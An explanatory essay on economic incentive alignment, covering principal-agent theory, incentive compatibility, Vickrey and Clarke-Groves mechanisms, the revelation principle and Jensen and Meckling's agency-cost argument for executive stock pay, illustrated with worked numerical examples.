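# Aligning Interests: Incentive Language in Mechanism Design, Executive Pay and AI

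## What do economists mean by aligning interests?

In economics, aligning interests means arranging payoffs so that when one person acts on another's behalf, what is best for the first is also best, or nearly best, for the second. Economists call the first person the agent and the second the principal. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent who has different interests or better information to act as the principal would want. Examples of principals and agents include shareholders and chief executives, clients and lawyers, and patients and doctors. Stephen Ross's 1973 paper *The Economic Theory of Agency* even included the state and the people it governs. Company boards later used the language of aligned interests to explain why they paid executives in stock, and later still a field of artificial intelligence (AI) research became known as alignment.

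### A shop and its manager

Suppose that the owner of a hardware shop (the principal) moves to another town and hires a manager (the agent) to run it. He wants profit. She wants a good income, free evenings and perhaps a job for her brother. If the owner could watch her work all day, this difference would matter little, because he could pay her according to what she did. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language account of the work behind that year's economics prize, says the problem arises only when two conditions both hold: the parties' interests conflict, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. An employee who always acted in both parties' interest would need no incentives. A fixed salary would suit her best, since an employer can usually bear financial risk more easily than an employee can.

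Suppose the shop earns an average of 90,000 a year before the manager's pay if she works hard, ordering carefully and staying late, and 60,000 if she coasts. She would want an extra 10,000 to make up for the burden of working hard. Since her effort adds 30,000, she and the owner can both gain from a deal in which she works hard for more pay. But the weather, the road works outside and the state of the building trade can raise or lower a year's profit by as much as 45,000. An owner who sees a profit of 80,000 cannot tell whether she worked hard in a poor year or coasted in a good one.

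This is hidden action, a term that comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) pointed out that chance is essential to it, because if the result depended only on the agent's action, the principal could infer the action from the result.

Hidden information is a different problem, and the owner cannot solve it by watching the manager. Suppose she stops stocking a brand of paint. The owner can see this, but he cannot judge whether it was the right decision, because she knows the customers and he does not. Or suppose he asks her how much the shop could sell next year so that he can set her a target. She knows it could easily sell a fifth more, but also that a modest answer will bring a modest target. Arrow's own example was the planned economy, where factories know how much they could produce, the central planners do not, and a factory that admits its full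 capacity can expect a higher target.

Capitalist firms have the same problem. In his economics prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalled his first job, as a mathematician running a large computer model for planning investment at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The model needed data from the factories, and the factory staff wanted to know which numbers would win their plants the most money. He came to doubt the data, partly because he suspected such gaming, and advised the company to drop the project.

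Many economists call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Both terms come from insurance, and Arrow thought they fitted only special cases.

### Trust, monitoring and pay

The owner can trust his manager, watch her, or change what she earns.

Trust is the cheapest solution where it works. The owner might hire his niece, or someone who values a good name in the town more than a few easy afternoons. Whole professions rely largely on trust. Arrow observed that the patient and the doctor fit the principal-agent model almost perfectly, since the patient cannot check the doctor's diligence, yet doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. He attributed much of doctors' discipline to a professional ethic they absorb in training, backed by formal punishment and reputation. The weakness of trust is that the owner has to know whom to trust, which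 is itself hidden information.

An owner can monitor a manager by counting the stock, telephoning at closing time, or forbidding any order above a certain sum. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) uses "monitoring" broadly, to include budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. Monitoring takes time and money, and Ross remarked that with many agents it might be feasible but not worth the expense. It also helps much less with the choice of paint than with closing time, because the owner sees the manager's decision without knowing what the manager knows.

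The owner can use pay to change what the manager gains by working, without having to watch her. Suppose the owner lowers her salary and gives her 40 percent of the profit. Hard work now brings her 12,000 in an average year (40 percent of 30,000) and costs her 10,000, so she works. Any share above a third would be enough. In the standard model, as Holmström sets it out, a contract has to meet two conditions: the effort the principal wants must be the agent's best choice, and the agent must do at least as well as she could elsewhere. Here the profit share makes hard work her best choice, and the salary she gets on top of it keeps her from leaving.

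Her 40 percent share also exposes her to the weather, which can raise or lower her pay by up to 18,000, so she will want higher average pay to accept the risk. The owner could instead rent her the shop for 50,000 a year and let her keep everything above that. She would then weigh every cost and benefit as an owner would. But in a bad year the shop earns only 45,000 even if she works hard, and she would lose 5,000. Arrow gave the same example with a landlord and a tenant farmer, and added that the scheme fails when the risks are large compared with the agent's wealth. This is why the president of a large corporation cannot be made to bear its swings in income.

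So the owner settles for giving the manager a share of the profit, which leaves some worthwhile work undone. If opening on Sundays would add 15,000 to profit and cost the manager 10,000 in lost weekends, the shop should open. But the manager's 40 percent share of the added profit is only 6,000, so it stays shut. Jensen and Meckling used the term agency costs for such losses, together with what the owner and manager spend on monitoring and on guarantees of good behaviour. These costs are why the definition at the start includes the words "or nearly best".

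### Three meanings of one phrase

An owner who says that he has aligned his manager's interests with his own could mean any of three things.

He could mean that she has come to want what he wants, which this report calls shared wants. In that case, she cares about the shop and would do what is good for it even on a fixed salary with nobody checking.

He could mean that her payoff moves with his, as it does under the 40 percent deal, even if she dislikes him and doesn't care about the shop. I will call this linked payoffs.

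Or he could mean only that she has nothing to gain by breaking the rules. If he asks her which of two paints sells better, and her wage, budget and target don't depend on her answer, she has no reason to lie. She also earns nothing extra if her answer helps the shop prosper. This is close to what economists mean by incentive compatibility, the property of rules under which nobody gains by cheating or misreporting.

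The three do not always occur together. A devoted manager on a fixed salary shares the owner's wants, but their payoffs are not linked. Paying the manager 40 percent of the profit links their payoffs, but if the owner calculates that share from accounts the manager draws up, the manager has a reason to overstate the profit that a fixed salary would not give her.

Economists mostly mean linked payoffs or the absence of any gain from cheating. Even when their wording suggests shared wants, the mathematics usually describes something else. Holmström speaks of early work on when the principal's and the agent's preferences over risky prospects will be "perfectly aligned", and Ross's paper has the condition. Write *w* for the total payoff, *f* for the agent's fee, *U* for the value the principal puts on money and *G* for the value the agent puts on it. The two have the same attitude to every gamble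 if

U(w − f) = a·G(f) + b, with a greater than zero,

that is, if the principal's satisfaction with what is left after the fee is just a rescaled version of the agent's satisfaction with the fee. The simplest case is two people with identical tastes for risk who split the profit in half. If the choice is between safe stock and a gamble on garden furniture, whichever one suits her will suit him, and Ross concluded that such an agent will always choose the act that the principal most desires. Neither has started to care about the other. The fee did the work. And it could do so because Ross assumed that the agent's choice affects both parties only through the payoff, which leaves out tired evenings and lost Sundays. Once the manager bears a private cost of effort, the match breaks down.

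Jensen and Meckling described the general problem as getting the agent to behave "as if" he were maximising the principal's welfare. This concerns the agent's behaviour and leaves his wants unchanged. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on Jensen, describes his central idea as the observation that individuals pursue their own objectives, and that the resulting conflicts impose costs which organizations have to manage. Nobody in this tradition proposes to remove the conflict by changing what managers want.

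In a longer scientific paper with the same title as its popular account, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said it would concentrate on "rational and selfish materialists", and defended the choice with evidence that people respond to material incentives. When an American car-glass company switched from fixed wages to payment by the piece, output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the rise came from the average worker doing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. This is good evidence that pay changes behaviour, though car-window installation is unusually easy to measure. The Academy also noted that its models can include unselfish agents, and that researchers have used the models to show why strong material rewards sometimes fail.

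The theorists themselves have had doubts. In 1984 Arrow listed the neglect of social rewards and penalties among the models' limits. Holmström, after 25 years of work on incentives, said in his lecture that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. Taking the agent's wants as given is therefore better read as a working assumption than as a finding about people.

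### Shares, bonuses and options

A large company may have many thousands of owners, and its chief executive works for them roughly as the manager works for the hardware shop's one owner in the other town. Boards have three main ways to link the executive's payoff to the owners'.

A share is one of the equal parts into which a company divides its ownership. Its holder gains when the price rises, loses when it falls, and receives any dividend the company pays. A bonus is a payment, usually in cash, that an employee receives for good performance, often for reaching a target. At the American chemical company Du Pont in the 1920s, managers drew bonuses from a fund that received money only after manufacturing had earned 6 percent on the capital it used. Holden (2005) studied this plan in *The Original Management Incentive Schemes*, along with one that Du Pont added in 1927, under which executives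 bought company stock at the market price with money the company lent them. In its annual report for 1932, Du Pont explained that the stock assured "a distinct mutuality of interest with other stockholders", an idea later described as aligning interests.

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets in advance, called the exercise price. Suppose a company gives its chief executive an option with an exercise price of 20 dollars. If the share price rises to 30 dollars, she can buy a share for 10 dollars less than it is worth. If the price falls to 15, she leaves the option unused and loses nothing, while a shareholder who bought at 20 is down 5. Her payoff rises and falls with the shareholders' when the price is above 20, but she does not share their losses when it drops below that.

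General Motors started a plan like Du Pont's in March 1930. The managers' fund bought GM stock at 40 dollars a share, mostly on credit. By July 1932 the stock was worth about 8 dollars, and the fund could not pay all the interest it owed. Holden thinks that if the managers had held options instead, the board would almost certainly have issued new ones at a lower exercise price. The directors resisted helping the managers for a time, but in 1934, with the stock back at 39.50, shareholders agreed to forgive the default interest and guarantee a price of 40. So even this plan, which was stricter than options, did not leave the managers with all the risk they had taken on.

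Stock-based pay rewards luck, just as the manager's 40 percent share of profits does when the weather affects sales. Share prices rise and fall with the whole economy, so an executive can earn more simply because she is in charge during a boom. The Academy's popular account recommends tying her pay to the company's share price relative to those of similar companies, much as the shop's owner might compare his profits with those of hardware shops in the next town.

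The economist Leonid Hurwicz worked out incentive compatibility between 1959 and 1972. Jensen and Meckling published their account of agency costs in 1976. During the 1980s and 1990s, economists and boards came to accept the argument for paying executives in stock. S&P 500 companies granted $11 billion in options in 1992 and $119 billion in 2000, according to figures Holden cites. AI researchers used the language of alignment in 2002 and took it up again in 2014.

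## What is incentive compatibility?

Incentive compatibility, the idea that nobody should gain by cheating or misreporting, grew out of a dispute about socialism. In the 1930s and 1940s, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek doubted that a central planner could run an economy well, while Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought that one could. Much of the dispute concerned information, because the planner would have to learn what each factory could make and what each household wanted, facts scattered among millions of people. Myerson (2007) explained in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that the debate was inconclusive because economists could prove that free markets use resources efficiently under some conditions, but this did not prove that a command economy would do worse.

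*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a dilemma for planners. A planning bureau that sends every factory detailed instructions needs an enormous amount of accurate information from the factories. A bureau that lets the factories decide needs much less, but it has to get their managers to follow its rules. Either way, the bureau depends on people who may gain by deceiving it, like the factory manager who hides his capacity to get an easier target.

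In a paper for a symposium at Stanford in June 1959, Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns every possible set of messages into an outcome. This definition let him compare markets and planned economies on equal terms. In a market the messages are offers to buy and sell, and in a planned economy they are production reports. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, say that his central step was to start from the results somebody might want and ask whether any set of rules would produce them, whereas economists had previously taken an institution and asked what results it produced.

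### When did the term appear?

Reference works disagree about when incentive compatibility originated. According to Neeman's encyclopedia entry *Mechanism Design*, Hurwicz coined the term in 1959. INFORMS dates the theory to around 1960, and Postlewaite and Schmeidler trace the concept to a paper they date to 1962. Most other accounts give 1972.

The dates 1959 and 1960 both refer to Hurwicz's paper for the Stanford symposium, whose proceedings, *Mathematical methods in the social sciences, 1959*, edited by Arrow, Karlin and Suppes (1960), came out the following year. The prize committee that honoured Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson in 2007 credited this paper with the idea of a mechanism. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) adds that early work dealt mostly with how much information and computing mechanisms need and left incentives aside. It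 credits incentive compatibility to a paper Hurwicz published in 1972. *Incentive Compatibility* (Ledyard, 1989) also credits the 1972 paper, citing page 320. *Leonid Hurwicz* (Arrow, 2022) gives the same date for the condition, and Arrow had co-edited the earlier volume. Hurwicz may have used the phrase before then, but 1972 is the best date for the concept.

### Two versions of the definition

Hurwicz called a mechanism incentive compatible if its participants, in Ledyard's words, "would not find it advantageous to violate the rules of the process". The most important violations are those nobody can detect. Suppose the rules of a market tell each buyer to take the price as given and say how much he wants at that price. A large buyer may push the price down by pretending to want less, and nobody can catch him because an honest buyer who wanted less would behave the same way.

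Economists now use two main definitions of incentive compatibility. Both apply to a direct mechanism, in which people report their private information and a rule turns the reports into an outcome and payments.

- In the dominant-strategy version, truthful reporting is each person's best choice whatever the others report. Nobody has to know or guess anything about anybody else.
- In the Bayesian version, truthful reporting is each person's best choice on average, given what she believes about the others and provided that they report truthfully too.

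The Bayesian condition is easier for a designer to meet, but it requires participants to have sound beliefs about one another. Myerson also extended the definition to hidden action. In his version, a mediator collects everyone's reports and recommends what each person should do. The plan is incentive compatible if honesty and obedience form an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by lying or disobeying when everyone else is honest and obedient.

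### A second-price auction

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey studied a simple dominant-strategy mechanism, the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a dealer values a clock at 100 and the highest rival bid is 80. If she bids 100, she wins, pays 80 and gains 20. Any other bid above 80 has the same result, while a bid below 80 would lose her the clock and the gain of 20. Now suppose the highest rival bid is 110. If she bids 100, she loses and pays nothing. Any other bid below 110 has the same result, while a bid above 110 would win her the clock for 110, 10 more than it is worth to her.

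Her bid decides whether she wins, but it doesn't affect the price she pays if she does. She wants to win whenever that price is below 100, and a bid of 100 wins in exactly those cases. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the winner pays her own bid, so an honest bid of 100 would gain the dealer nothing. She would do best to bid just above the highest rival bid, which is 80, but she doesn't know what that bid is and has to guess.

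If the rival's bid of 80 is honest, he would have won a clock worth 80 to him had the dealer not taken part. The price she pays in a second-price auction therefore equals the value the other bidders lose because she took part.

### A playground for three neighbours

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973 found payments of this kind for goods that people have to share. Economists had generally believed that nobody could get honest answers about how much people valued such goods. Paul Samuelson had argued in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals", pretending to care less about a shared good than he does.

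Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to build a playground on their lane. After paying an equal share of the cost, Anna would be 50 better off and Boris 20 better off, while Clara, who works nights, would be 40 worse off. The total is +30, so the playground is worth building. But if the organiser adds up what people tell him, Anna can claim 500 and Clara −500.

Under Clarke's rule, the organiser builds the playground if the reported values add up to more than zero, and charges each person for any loss that their report causes the other two. Without Anna, the total for Boris and Clara is 20 − 40 = −20, so the playground would not be built. Her report gets it built, which leaves them 20 worse off in total, so she pays 20. Without Boris the total is +10, and without Clara it is +70. The playground would be built in either case, so neither of them pays anything.

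| | Value of the playground | Payment | Payoff | Group's total | Best total for the other two without this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Boris | +20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Clara | −40 | 0 | −40 | 30 | 70 |

In every row, the payoff equals the group's total minus the last column. This holds in general. Write *d* for the decision, *v*ᵢ(*d*) for its value to person *i*, and *h*ᵢ for the best total that the others could reach without her. She pays *h*ᵢ minus the total that the others actually get, so

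payoff of *i* = *v*ᵢ(d) − [*h*ᵢ − (others' total under d)] = (group's total under d) − *h*ᵢ.

The term *h*ᵢ depends only on what the others report, so she cannot change it. Her report can change only the decision, and the best decision for her is the one that makes the group's total largest. If she tells the truth, the organiser will choose that decision. Clara, for instance, could stop the playground by claiming a loss of 80, but Anna and Boris would then lose 70, and she would have to pay 70 to avoid a loss of 40. In general, truth-telling is best for each person whenever the extra term in her payment does not depend on her own report (Holmström, 1979).

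This payment rule aligns interests in the strictest sense. Anna gains the full 100 from every 100 that her report adds to the group's total. The shop manager kept the shop shut on Sundays because she gained only 40 from every 100 she added to profit.

The organiser could go further and drop *h*ᵢ, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences does in its simplest version of the rule. Anna would still pay 20, but Boris would receive 10 and Clara 70. Each would end up with 30, the group's total, and somebody outside the group would have to provide 60. Subtracting *h*ᵢ removes this subsidy without changing the incentives.

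Groves modeled a conglomerate whose head makes decisions that affect every division, such as how to share out a scarce resource, and relies on the division managers' reports. A manager who cares only about his own division's profit may gain by lying. Under Groves's solution, each manager keeps his division's profit, receives the profit that the head expects all the other divisions to make, and pays a fixed charge, which Groves compared to a franchise price. The head does not need to check whether the reports are accurate.

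He also noted that ordinary profit-sharing would work in the model if all the profits went to the head first, and that any positive share, however small, would be enough. His managers bear no private cost of effort, so a penny can sway them. The size of the shop manager's share mattered because she does bear such a cost.

The guarantee covers only people who act alone. If Boris reports 40 instead of 20, he loses nothing, but Anna's payment falls from 20 to zero because the other two no longer appear to lose from the playground. Anna would therefore have good reason to reward Boris for changing his report.

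### The revelation principle

Clarke's organiser asks people directly for the truth, but in most real institutions people haggle, bluff and hold things back. The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism with the same outcome. Any outcome that haggling can reach in equilibrium can therefore also be reached by a scheme that gives people no reason to lie.

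The proof starts with any equilibrium of any mechanism, where each person sends the message that suits her best given her private information. Suppose a trusted mediator now asks each person for her information, works out the message she would have sent, and sends it for her. If she lies, he sends the message that suits someone with different information. She could have sent that message herself under the old rules, and it would have left her no better off. So she has no reason to lie, and the outcome is the same as before.

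Myerson illustrates the principle with a single sale. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer. Each knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends the price halfway between them. This plan isn't incentive compatible, though it seems fair, because a seller who values the object at 0 does better by claiming 80. If he tells the truth, he gets 10 from one kind of buyer and 50 from the other, an average of 30. If he claims 80, he sells only to the buyer who values it at 100, but at a price of 90, so he averages 45.

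In one equilibrium of this arrangement, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer answers honestly, so they trade at 90 when the buyer's value is 100 and otherwise don't trade. The mediator could get the same result by ignoring the seller's report and proposing 90, and then neither the buyer nor the seller would have any reason to lie.

The example shows that incentive compatibility guarantees little by itself. A plan that ignores the seller's report gives him no reason to lie, but it may still be bad. The property means only that a designer who assumes honest reports will predict the outcome correctly.

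The revelation principle shortens the search for good rules because the designer can look only at direct mechanisms in which no one gains by lying, and can write that condition as a set of inequalities. For the single sale, Myerson found that the best plan has the two trade for certain at 50 if the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100. If only one of them is that eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the other with no gain. The eager seller then averages 33.33 whether he lies or not. Under this plan, a trade that would have benefited both fails to happen one time in twelve, and by the principle, no other way of bargaining can reduce that figure.

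Allan Gibbard stated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, Holmström and Myerson among them, extended it independently over the next few years. The principle does not rule out that a mechanism has several equilibria and that people settle on a bad one. In 1977, Maskin gave the first general account of when a designer can ensure that every equilibrium is good.

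### What no mechanism can do

Hurwicz also proved in his 1972 paper that in a standard exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, no mechanism can make truth a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off than if she had kept her own goods, and also reach an efficient result. A result is efficient if no other distribution would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The proof applies to ordinary markets too, where a large buyer can gain by understating his wants. But Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that when people trade by submitting demand schedules, a single person in a large economy usually gains little by misreporting.

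Truthfulness is harder to guarantee in voting. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only voting rule that always makes truth a dominant strategy is dictatorship, in which one person, named in advance, gets her favourite option. Under any other rule, some voter will sometimes do better by misstating her preferences, like a supporter of a hopeless candidate who votes for her second choice. Clarke's rule escapes this result because it uses money and assumes that paying more or less does not change how much a person wants the playground.

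But Clarke's rule leaves the organiser with the 20 he collected from Anna, and he cannot simply hand it back. Suppose he splits it equally among the three neighbours. If Boris reports his true value of 20, he gets back about 7. If he reports 1, the playground still goes ahead, but Anna's payment rises to 39 and Boris gets back 13, so he gains by lying. The organiser can avoid this by throwing the money away, but that is a waste.

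Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that payments can balance exactly if telling the truth only has to be the best choice on average. But some people would then prefer to stay out, so the scheme works only if participation is compulsory. Clara would also rather stay out, because the playground leaves her 40 worse off even though she pays no charge. If a project needs everyone's consent and people can misreport, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy's committee used this result to help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where such decisions required unanimity.

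Before d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published their scheme, Ledyard (1978) conjectured in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* that it was "almost impossible" to design a mechanism compatible with both individual incentives and efficiency. The conjecture was based on Hurwicz's proof, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem on voting, and similar findings. Later work treated incentives as a constraint, like a shortage of land or steel, and looked for the best result possible under it.

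Myerson applied this approach to the original dispute about socialism. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time with a diligent manager, and a quarter of the time with one who abuses his position to pocket private benefits worth 30. Since diligence raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, he will be diligent only if success leaves him at least 120 better off than failure. He therefore collects at least 60 on average, less whatever he has put at risk himself. The project's average surplus is only 20, so everyone else loses unless he has put at least 40 of his own at risk. A society in which nobody owns that much has to let managers take a large share of the profits or run the project at a loss.

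The answer changes if the problem is hidden information. Suppose that managers are either competent or incompetent and that each knows which he is. A state that pays them no more than their time is worth can ask them which they are, since an incompetent manager gains nothing by getting the job. Under capitalism, investors compete to back good managers and so leave them the profits, which gives incompetent managers a reason to pose as good ones. In Myerson's models, private ownership makes it easier to motivate hidden effort but harder to get people to report their information truthfully.

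### Did mechanism designers speak of aligning interests?

The early work uses different vocabulary. Hurwicz chose the word "compatible", which Ledyard explains as whether a mechanism fits the "natural" incentives of its participants. On this view, participants already have incentives, and the designer has to find rules that work despite them. Myerson speaks of honesty and obedience.

Groves came closest to the later idea of aligning interests, though his paper does not use the word "align". He described his problem as "inducing the members of an organization to behave as if they formed a team". Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had developed the theory of teams, in which members share a goal and differ only in what they know. In such a team, Groves wrote, there is "no conflict of interest" and so no incentive problem. He wanted the same behaviour from people who did not share the goal. Pratt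 and Zeckhauser drew the same contrast between a team, where "interests are fully shared", and an architect, who needs a fee schedule that gives him "an appropriate interest in holding down construction costs".

Hervé Moulin did use the word later, in his foreword to Trockel's *Social Design* (2019), a volume in memory of Hurwicz, where he wrote that Bayesian mechanisms "may or may not align incentives and full efficiency". Even there, the alignment is between a person's incentives and a property of the outcome, and doesn't involve a principal's interests.

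Groves's "as if" is the closest wording to the boardroom phrase "aligning interests". Jensen and Meckling used the same two words three years later about the managers of companies with outside shareholders.

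## How did agency theory argue for paying executives in stock?

Large American companies paid managers in bonuses and stock long before economists had a theory of why they should. Du Pont's first bonus plans date from 1909. Under the stock plan it added in 1927, which Holden studied, executives took out loans of seven to ten years at a market rate of interest. Fifty-eight managers bought an average of more than $152,000 of stock each in 1930, when the company's highest-paid officer earned less than $100,000 a year.

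Holden attributes the timing to reorganizations at General Motors in 1920 and Du Pont in 1921, which split the companies into divisions and let executives below the president make many more decisions. Each company was now in the position of the shop owner who has moved to another town, so it made sense to give those executives a reason to think like owners.

The General Motors plan recovered after its rescue in 1934. By the time it ended in March 1937, each $1,000 the managers had invested had grown to $12,595, a return of 43.6 percent a year, although the share price had risen by only 7.2 percent a year. The rest came from bonuses, dividends and borrowing, since the managers' fund had paid only $5 million of the original $55 million in cash. In the mid-1950s both companies changed to stock options, which Holden finds puzzling. The usual explanation is that a 1950 law let executives pay 25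 percent tax on option gains instead of income tax, whose top rate was above 90 percent, but gains on ordinary shares were already taxed at the lower rate.

Five years after Du Pont adopted its plan, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They described the separation of ownership and control, in which a large company's owners are too many and too scattered to run it, and its managers own little of it. Adam Smith had made the same complaint in 1776, writing that directors who manage "other people's money" will not watch over it as partners watch over their own. In the research review *Executive Compensation*, Murphy (1999) traces agency theory from Berle and Means to Jensen and Meckling, who built a model of the problem.

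### Why would a part-owner buy a jet?

*On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (Gindis, 2020) reports that a colleague invited Jensen and Meckling to give a provocative lecture in Switzerland, along the lines of Milton Friedman's argument that the business of business is to make profits. They had not set out to write about managers' pay, but while preparing the lecture they became convinced that they could not claim companies actually maximise profits, because a company consists of people who each have their own aims. The first journal they tried rejected the resulting paper, which came out in 1976 in a journal Jensen had helped to found.

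Jensen and Meckling start their argument with a manager who owns the whole company. Suppose a founder owns and runs a company worth $20 million and would like a company jet. The jet would cost the company $1 million, net of any benefit to the business, and flying in it is worth $150,000 to him. As sole owner he would bear the whole cost, so he doesn't buy it.

Now suppose that he sells 90 percent of the shares and stays on as manager. The jet still costs the company 1,000,000, but his own shares fall in value by only 100,000. He buys the jet because it is worth 150,000 to him. His tastes and honesty are the same, but he now bears only a tenth of the cost. He would buy the jet whenever he owned less than 15 percent of the shares.

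Any sale of shares starts this process. Jensen and Meckling show that a manager with 95 percent of the stock will spend the company's money on his own comfort until the last dollar spent is worth only 95 cents to him. They use comforts such as office furnishings because these are easy to model, but they think another loss is probably more important. As his share falls, the manager has less reason to take the trouble to find and learn about new ventures, so the company may miss opportunities that outsiders never hear about.

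The founder has cheated the people who bought the 90 percent only if they expected him to go on as before. In that case, they would pay 18 million for shares that are worth 17.1 million once he has bought the jet. But investors can anticipate the purchase, and if they do, they will value the company at 19 million and pay only 17.1 million.

| In millions of dollars | Company's value | Founder's cash from the sale | Founder's remaining shares | Value of the jet to him | Founder's total |
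|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares, no jet | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 |
| Sells 90 percent, investors don't foresee the jet | 19.00 | 18.00 | 1.90 | 0.15 | 20.05 |
| Sells 90 percent, investors foresee the jet | 19.00 | 17.10 | 1.90 | 0.15 | 19.15 |
| Sells 90 percent, with an audit that prevents the jet | 19.80 | 17.82 | 1.98 | 0 | 19.80 |

In the third row, the investors get what they paid for and the founder is 850,000 worse off than when he owned everything. Jensen and Meckling prove this in general. Write *a* for the fraction he keeps and *V* for what the company will be worth once he behaves as a part-owner. Investors pay (1 − *a*)*V* and his own shares are worth *aV*, so his wealth after the sale is

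(1 − a)V + aV = V.

The whole fall in the company's value comes out of his pocket, however small the fraction he keeps.

The founder would therefore like to promise not to buy the jet. But investors know that once he has their money, the jet will again cost him 100,000 and be worth 150,000 to him, so he needs a promise that somebody can enforce. Suppose that an annual audit and a rule against buying aircraft would cost the company 200,000 in all. The founder will want them, because they raise his total from 19.15 to 19.80 million. Jensen and Meckling show that it makes no difference whether the investors or the manager arrange and pay for the audit, since the share price adjusts either way. This is how they explain why companies volunteer for audits and accept restrictions.

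If the audit cost 900,000, the founder would end up with 19.10 million, less than he would have with the jet. He and the investors would then put up with the jet. The 1,000,000 it takes off the company's value would be what Jensen and Meckling call the residual loss, the part of agency costs that no worthwhile check can remove. They argue this outcome is not wasteful in any useful sense, and that calling it inefficient because a perfectly obedient manager would do better is like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce. The founder sells shares only if he has a better use for the money, such as a profitable expansion he can't afford alone, or spreading his wealth so that one bad year can't ruin him.

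Jensen and Meckling differed from Berle and Means, who, as Gindis puts it, had assumed that managers' freedom would go unchecked. Jensen and Meckling asked why, if that were so, millions of people kept handing their savings to managers who cared so little about them. They answered that investors pay less for shares in companies they expect managers to run badly, so the people who sell the shares have a reason to accept checks on managers.

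The argument depends on investors being right on average about how managers will behave. It also describes a founder who sells part of a company, which limits its use to a board. A chief executive hired from outside to run a company with a hundred thousand shareholders has sold them nothing, so she doesn't pay for a company jet through a lower share price. The founder paid if investors foresaw the expense long ago, and the present shareholders pay if they didn't, but neither case gives her a reason to refuse the jet. Near the end of their paper, Jensen and Meckling call it one of the most serious limitations of their analysis that they had not applied it to very large corporations whose managers own little or no stock.

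### Did Jensen and Meckling recommend stock pay?

Jensen and Meckling mention incentive pay twice, briefly. The first passage lists ways outside shareholders can control a manager like the founder. Along with auditing and budget limits, it includes incentive pay that would "more closely identify the manager's interests with those of the outside equity holders". Boards later used "align" to express this idea, but the paper does not appear to use that word.

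Jensen and Meckling's analysis of debt works against the idea that more stock is always better. An entrepreneur who puts in 10,000 dollars and borrows 100 million gains nearly everything if a wild venture succeeds, while his lenders lose nearly everything if it fails, so he will favour wild ventures. Jensen and Meckling compare him to someone playing poker with borrowed money and a tiny stake of his own. He is the only shareholder, so his payoff is perfectly linked to the shareholders', which makes him dangerous to the lenders. He could remove the temptation by holding the same fraction of the company's debt as of its stock. Then, if he moved wealth from lenders to shareholders, he would lose as much as a lender as he gained as a shareholder.

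A hired manager may instead be more cautious than shareholders would like. Her salary resembles a loan to the company, because she loses it in a bankruptcy and it doesn't grow when the company thrives. One solution, they suggest, is incentive pay or stock options, which pay off only when the company does very well. They add that companies seemed to be doing this already.

In a 2021 ProMarket column, the economist Alex Edmans concludes that Jensen and Meckling's paper does not analyse executive pay at all, and that critics who blame it for short-term bonuses have misread it. He is largely right. Jensen and Meckling say that most earlier work on agency asked how to design the agent's contract, whereas they assume people have solved that problem and ask what forms of ownership result. Edmans's practical lesson is that a chief executive should stay an owner and hold her stock for the long term.

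He also argues that agency costs in the paper are losses of the shareholders' welfare, which can include good relations with employees or gifts to charity, and so cannot be reduced to the share price. This holds for the founder, whose non-monetary benefits the paper counts in full. It holds less well for outside investors, because the paper assumes throughout that they gain from owning shares only through their wealth or cash flows. In this model, a manager whose interests matched theirs would care only about money.

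### How large should the manager's share be?

A large share of the profit also brings a large share of the risk, as the shop manager in the first section showed. This limits how much of the company a board can have its chief executive own, even though the jet argument alone might favor as much as possible. Jensen and Meckling knew that the value of managers' holdings could swing sharply. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which the median value of chief executives' stock in their own companies fell from $1.3 million at the end of 1972 to $557,000 a year later.

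*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyzes the general form of this problem, in which the principal sees a result, such as the year's profit, and has to decide what to pay for each possible result. Holmström showed that pay should be higher for the results that hard work makes more likely. The contract should use further information only if it helps to reveal how hard the agent worked, since otherwise it just adds risk. Du Pont had already followed this principle in 1927. It owned about a third of General Motors, and it calculated its executives' bonuses without the earnings on that stake, over which they had no influence.

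Holden describes the theorem as saying that pay should not depend on things the agent cannot influence. This fits the Du Pont case but is slightly too narrow. A chief executive can't influence her competitors' share prices, but the theorem supports measuring her against them because they help show how much of her own company's gain was luck.

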